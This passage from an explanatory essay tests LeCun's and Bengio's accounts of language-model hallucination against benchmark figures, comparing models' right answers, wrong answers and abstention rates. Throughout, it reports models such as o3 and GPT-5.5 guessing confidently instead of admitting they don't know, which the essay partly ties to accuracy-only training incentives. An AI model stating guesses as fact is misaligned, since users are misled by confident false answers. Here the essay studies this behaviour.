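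He would also object that RLCR gives only the probability that the model's own answer is right, while the Predictor is meant to give mutually consistent probabilities for any statements a user puts to it. A model trained to abstain gives even less information, since a user learns only whether its confidence passed the threshold. Tran's finding that a model's different confidence signals disagree suggests that chatbots' answers do not all follow from one set of probabilities.

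The experiments mostly support Bengio's complaint that users have no reliable way to ask a model what it represents as true. Researchers found the best signals by training probes or asking the same question repeatedly, and models' stated confidence was the least reliable measure in Kumaran's comparison. Even perfect access to the internal signal would not remove popular misconceptions if that signal amounts to agreement with most of the training text. Users would get a better account of what people say, but the problem Bengio started from is that models report what people say.

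## How hallucination rates have changed since 2023

LeCun and Bengio describe the causes of hallucination rather than its rates, but each diagnosis suggests which errors should become rarer as models improve and which should remain. Companies and outside testers have published enough figures to check some of these implications.

### What each diagnosis implies

The two diagnoses lead to different predictions about long answers. If LeCun is right, then in every autoregressive model the chance that an answer contains a false statement should climb towards certainty as the answer gets longer, and better training should only delay this. Bengio's argument gives length no special role. A long answer contains more claims than a short one, and the model does not indicate its uncertainty about any of them.

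Bengio and LeCun also differ on what happens when developers train a model to abstain. Bengio blames the training target, so rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty should remove many false statements even if the design stays the same and the model learns no new facts. LeCun thinks training covers the questions people commonly ask and fails on the rest. On his view, a model trained to decline some unanswerable questions should still answer unfamiliar ones with nonsense.

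Under both diagnoses, larger models should know more and so make fewer mistakes. Bengio's diagnosis also implies that a larger model should attempt the questions it still cannot answer about as readily as a small model does, because pretraining does not reward admitting ignorance. LeCun's diagnosis implies only that some errors will remain at any size.

Errors on rare facts don't help decide between the two diagnoses, because both predict them. LeCun expects these errors because no training set covers everything, and Bengio expects them because a model with little evidence still imitates writers who had the answer. The bound for one-off facts also implies such errors in any calibrated pretrained model. Improvements from search tools are weak evidence too, since a document that states the missing fact should help on either account. Popular misconceptions are an exception, because a search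 may return more pages that repeat them. Bengio's diagnosis therefore implies that search should help less with a misconception than with an obscure birthday.

### Three ways to compute a rate

The longest comparable series of hallucination rates comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A program built on a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The questions are difficult, so the results do not show how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use.

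When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported the highest accuracy the company had ever recorded on this test, 57%, along with a hallucination rate of 86%. Both figures are correct. Out of every 100 questions, the model answered 57 correctly and about 37 wrongly, and it declined or only partly answered the other 6. The same 37 wrong answers give three different rates:

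- 37% of all questions;
- 39% of the questions it attempted (37 out of 94, if the 6 were all refusals);
- 86% of the questions it did not answer correctly (37 out of 43).

Artificial Analysis publishes the last of these. It measures what a model does when it lacks the right answer, and not how often the model is wrong. A model that answered 99 questions correctly and one wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100% on this definition, and one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The share of all questions answered wrongly is

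wrong = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

which for GPT-5.5 is 0.43 × 0.86, or about 0.37. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. GPT-5.5 scored 20. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33, although it knew slightly less, because its hallucination rate was 50%.

### Results on one test

Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025 but also ran it on older models, so models released since 2024 can be compared on the same questions. The table gives results for OpenAI's models per 100 questions. All rows but the last come from the March 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page, and the number of wrong answers is calculated with the formula above.

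| Model | Released | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate (share of questions not answered correctly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, November version | November 2024 | 20 | 30 | 38% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35 | 45 | 69% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 38 | 54 | 87% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | August 2025 | 41 | 49 | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | November 2025 | 38 | 32 | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 (extra high) | December 2025 | 44 | 45 | 80% |
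| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 86% |

Right answers nearly tripled, but wrong answers did not fall steadily. Wrong answers rose by more than right answers did from o1 to o3, the reasoning model that succeeded it. GPT-4.1, which came out in the same month as o3 and does not write out its reasoning before answering, gave 60 wrong answers, twice as many as GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 lost most of that gain. Part of the increase from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 may come from the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 gave 38 right answers and 38 wrong ones.

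Among other companies' models, wrong answers also fell in some cases and rose in others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 53 wrong answers, Gemini 3 Pro 40 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 22. With reasoning switched on, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet gave 22 right answers and 22 wrong ones, while its successor, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave 32 of each.

The best scores on the index have improved quickly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones at launch, and the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 33 by March 2026 and still led in late April, according to the *AA-Omniscience* results page at the time. By September, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 with the highest accuracy, 67%, so it was still wrong on about 24 questions in 100. Claude Opus 4.7 got fewer wrong in April,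 but it answered only about 46 correctly.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so later scores are not comparable with earlier ones. On the new set, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) put Gemini 4 Carbon first, with an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply about 59 right and 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Developers could train on the tenth of the questions that the company has published, but this probably explains little of the improvement, because scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

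Individual entries may be unreliable. The March page gave Claude 4.1 Opus a hallucination rate of 0%, which is probably a gap in the data, because the company had measured 48% at launch.

### Two small models with similar accuracy

Two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and its successor GPT-5 mini, most clearly illustrate the difference between knowing and guessing. Kalai and colleagues compared them on SimpleQA using OpenAI's own measurements. Artificial Analysis independently tested both models on its own questions and varied GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort.

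| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SimpleQA (OpenAI's figures) | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | SimpleQA (OpenAI's figures) | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| o4-mini (high) | AA-Omniscience | 25 | 60 | 15 |
| GPT-5 mini (minimal) | AA-Omniscience | 18 | 72 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini (medium) | AA-Omniscience | 22 | 33 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini (high) | AA-Omniscience | 24 | 41 | 35 |

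For every 100 SimpleQA questions, GPT-5 mini declined 51 more than o4-mini, gave 49 fewer wrong answers and gave only 2 fewer right ones. If o4-mini had declined 51 questions at random, it would have lost about 12 right answers. GPT-5 mini therefore abstained mostly where it would have been wrong. It was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Some of this may reflect differences in what the two models know.

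Plain accuracy also understates how many questions GPT-5 mini could answer, because it gives no credit for abstaining and the model abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question, including when to guess, GPT-5 mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy.

The independent test confirms the direction of the result but shows a smaller difference, 41 wrong answers against 60. In this test, GPT-5 mini's caution depended on its reasoning effort. With minimal effort, it rarely declined to answer and gave more wrong answers than o4-mini. With medium effort, it gave the fewest wrong answers. With high effort, it gave two more right answers and eight more wrong ones than with medium effort.

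### Knowing more and declining more

A change in wrong answers can be divided between the two parts of the formula, accuracy and the hallucination rate. The accuracy share is the change that would have happened if accuracy had changed but the hallucination rate had not. The rest comes from the change in the hallucination rate, which mostly reflects how often the model declines to answer. Calculating the hallucination rate's share first would give slightly different results, and rounding leaves some rows of the table off by one.

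| Older model → newer model | Wrong answers per 100 | Change due to accuracy | Change due to hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 → o3 | 45 → 54 | −3 | +11 |
| o3 → GPT-5.5 | 54 → 37 | −16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | 53 → 40 | −15 | +2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 → 22 | +1 | −18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku → Claude 4.5 Haiku (no reasoning) | 65 → 21 | +3 | −46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.7 | 32 → 20 | 0 | −13 |

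Hallucination rates have fallen for two separate reasons. Models have learned more facts, and some now decline to answer more often when they don't know. Between o3 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's models learned many more facts but hardly changed how they behaved when they lacked the answer. Artificial Analysis likewise attributes most of GPT-5.5's 14-point gain on the index over GPT-5.4 to knowledge. Google's models improved in the same way up to Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro then cut wrong answers by almost half while accuracy stayed at about 55%. Anthropic's smallest model, Haiku, became slightly less accurate between versions 3 and 4.5 but gave a third as many wrong answers.

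The rise from o1 to o3 also came from a change in behaviour. o3's greater knowledge alone would have removed about 3 wrong answers in 100, but it declined to answer so much less often that wrong answers rose by 9 overall. One would expect this if OpenAI had trained and selected o3 by accuracy, but the figures do not show why it guessed more.

The row for o3 and GPT-5.5 is the most informative for Bengio's diagnosis. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points while the hallucination rate stayed at 86% or 87%, so a model can learn a lot without becoming more likely to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. The Gemini and Claude rows show that developers can change this behaviour within an ordinary language model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's extra abstentions were as selective as GPT-5 mini's, since it lost less than one right answer in 100 compared with its predecessor. That supports Bengio's view that the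 fault lies in what developers reward. It also counts against the expectation that a model trained to abstain would still answer unfamiliar questions, because the benchmark covers 42 specialised topics and most of its questions are not public.

But the results only partly support Bengio. Kalai and colleagues' account of scoring incentives also predicts that a model will abstain more once its developers stop rewarding guesses, and it does not require a system that computes the probability of every claim. Artificial Analysis gave developers a reason to care about wrong answers by including the benchmark among the ten tests in version 4.0 of its main model ranking. Some of the largest falls appeared while that version was in use, though the figures are not enough to establish that the ranking caused them.

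The penalty did not change every developer's choices. GPT-5.5 ranked first overall despite its hallucination rate. Compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it gave about 2 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones per 100 questions, which lowered its index score by 13 points. When each error subtracts one point, a model scores better by withholding answers this unlikely to be right.

### Reasoning before answering

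Many models can answer directly or write out a chain of thought first. Artificial Analysis tested both versions of several models, which comes close to isolating the effect of reasoning:

| Model | Right, without → with reasoning | Wrong, without → with | Hallucination rate, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 29 → 38 | 64 → 32 | 90% → 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41 → 46 | 45 → 32 | 75% → 60% |
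| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 → 33 | 71 → 54 | 93% → 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46 → 54 | 49 → 42 | 90% → 92% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23 → 34 | 37 → 42 | 48% → 65% |
| GLM-4.6 | 21 → 27 | 52 → 69 | 66% → 95% |

Reasoning raised accuracy in all six models. This was not obvious in advance, because factual questions require recall, not calculation. One possible explanation is that a model that considers a question from several angles before answering has more chances to recall the fact. For a typical question that leads to the kind of error Kim and colleagues call a semantic illusion, only 13% to 17% of rephrasings produced the right answer.

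The effect of reasoning on wrong answers depends on the model. GPT-5.1 gave half as many wrong answers when it reasoned. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.6 gave more, because reasoning led them to answer questions they would otherwise have declined. GLM-4.6 declined or partly answered about 27 questions in 100 without reasoning and 4 with it. More reasoning does not always reduce wrong answers further. GPT-5 gave 62 wrong answers with minimal effort, 47 with low effort, and 49 with medium or high effort, although its right answers kept increasing.

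The choice of hallucination rate can mislead. Reasoning reduced Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers from 49 to 42 but raised its published hallucination rate. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, and the number of those questions fell by a larger proportion.

By LeCun's formula, the hundreds or thousands of extra tokens in a chain of thought should have made the final answers less accurate, but in these comparisons the extra tokens made them more accurate. He has made an exception for chains of thought, so the result counts against the simple formula more than against his considered view. The benchmark's questions call for short answers, so the results don't bear on Chakrabarti's findings about long ones.

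### Searching for the answer

Search tools can also reduce hallucinations by supplying the missing fact. In its summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI mentions that some models reach nearly 100% accuracy on SimpleQA, and so hardly hallucinate on it, but doesn't name them or say whether they could search. None of the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' own experiment came close, so the near-perfect scores probably depended on looking answers up.

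Google's FACTS Leaderboard benchmark scores how faithfully a model uses a supplied document separately from what the model can recall unaided, and has two further parts. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* concludes that search tools help, with the caveat that Google is itself a developer in the field it is measuring. Ackermann and Emanuilov's results with retrieved documents suggest how large the benefit can be when the documents contain the answer.

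A model with a search tool still needs to recognise its own ignorance, because it has to decide whether to search and know what to look for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP" that clearly refers to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model unfamiliar with the protocol may search for an invented phrase such as "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. The chatbots that made up meanings for PGGB could have made the same mistake even with a search tool.

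Having the right information is also not always enough. Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two language models. The errors that no rephrasing could correct were the hardest to fix, even for methods that supplied outside knowledge, although one would expect outside knowledge to matter most for those errors. Some questions also have no answer to find. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model cannot find an unlisted birthday however well it searches, so a model that can search still needs to abstain on such questions.

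All this fits both diagnoses equally well. A search tool supplies the information LeCun says models lack and the evidence Bengio says they lack, without changing the architecture or the training target. A more useful experiment would test models with a search tool on both popular misconceptions and obscure facts, to see whether the misconceptions are harder to remove.

### Model size

Among models whose developers publish their weights, larger ones tend to know more. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, right answers rose from 13 in 100 with 4 billion parameters to 15 with 9 billion, 21 with 27 billion and 31 with 397 billion. Wrong answers fell much less, from 70 to 61, and the hallucination rate rose from 80% to 89% because the largest model was less likely than the 4-billion-parameter one to decline when it did not know the answer. Where Artificial Analysis listed two versions of a model, these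 figures are for the reasoning version.

This pattern follows from Bengio's diagnosis, but it has exceptions because post-training can matter more than size. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored higher on the index than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%.

Very small models can also have low rates. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, answered only about 1 question in 100 correctly, but its hallucination rate was 37%, less than half that of the larger Qwen3.5 models. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate of any model on the benchmark, at 1%. These results agree with the claim by Kalai and colleagues that a small model can know its limits. But a low hallucination rate alone is not enough to recommend a model, since a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every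 question.

### A diffusion model on the same test

Artificial Analysis also tested a text-diffusion model, Mercury 2, from the start-up Inception. It gave 20 right answers and 73 wrong ones, a hallucination rate of 92%.

Autoregressive models with about the same accuracy varied widely in how many wrong answers they gave. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, at high effort, gave 22 right answers and 72 wrong ones, almost the same result as Mercury 2. Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning, gave 22 right answers and 22 wrong ones, so the two autoregressive models differed from each other much more than gpt-oss-120B differed from Mercury 2. Mercury 2 is only one diffusion model, with its own training data, so the comparison is not conclusive. But it gives no sign that changing the order of writing reduces hallucination, and it suggests that what developers train a model to do when it lacks the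 answer matters far more.

### The errors that remain

LeCun's claim that language models "cannot be made factual" is hard to reconcile with the record if it means that little progress is possible. Within two years, the share of these difficult questions that autoregressive models answered correctly rose from about a third to two thirds, and the most cautious models came to give wrong answers to only a few in 100. Kalai and colleagues also say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models.

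The record is consistent with the weaker claim that some errors always remain. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the revised test, at 4%, but it was outside the top three on the index, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The models that answered most of the questions correctly were wrong on roughly a fifth of them. So far, developers have had to choose between a model that gives more answers and one that gives fewer false ones.

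The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. Kim and colleagues found that detection methods flag confident errors less often than answers in which the model expresses uncertainty. As models learn to say when they are unsure, their remaining mistakes are increasingly confident, so detectors are more likely to miss them and readers have no reason to check. A published rate that counts every wrong answer alike does not show this change.

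These series also leave out the case that Bengio's diagnosis fits best, in which a model repeats a popular falsehood. The questions in AA-Omniscience come from authoritative sources and concern specialised facts, where models usually fail because a detail is missing or only partly learned. A model could do well on these questions by often declining to answer, yet still state popular falsehoods with complete confidence because their familiarity gives it no reason to decline.
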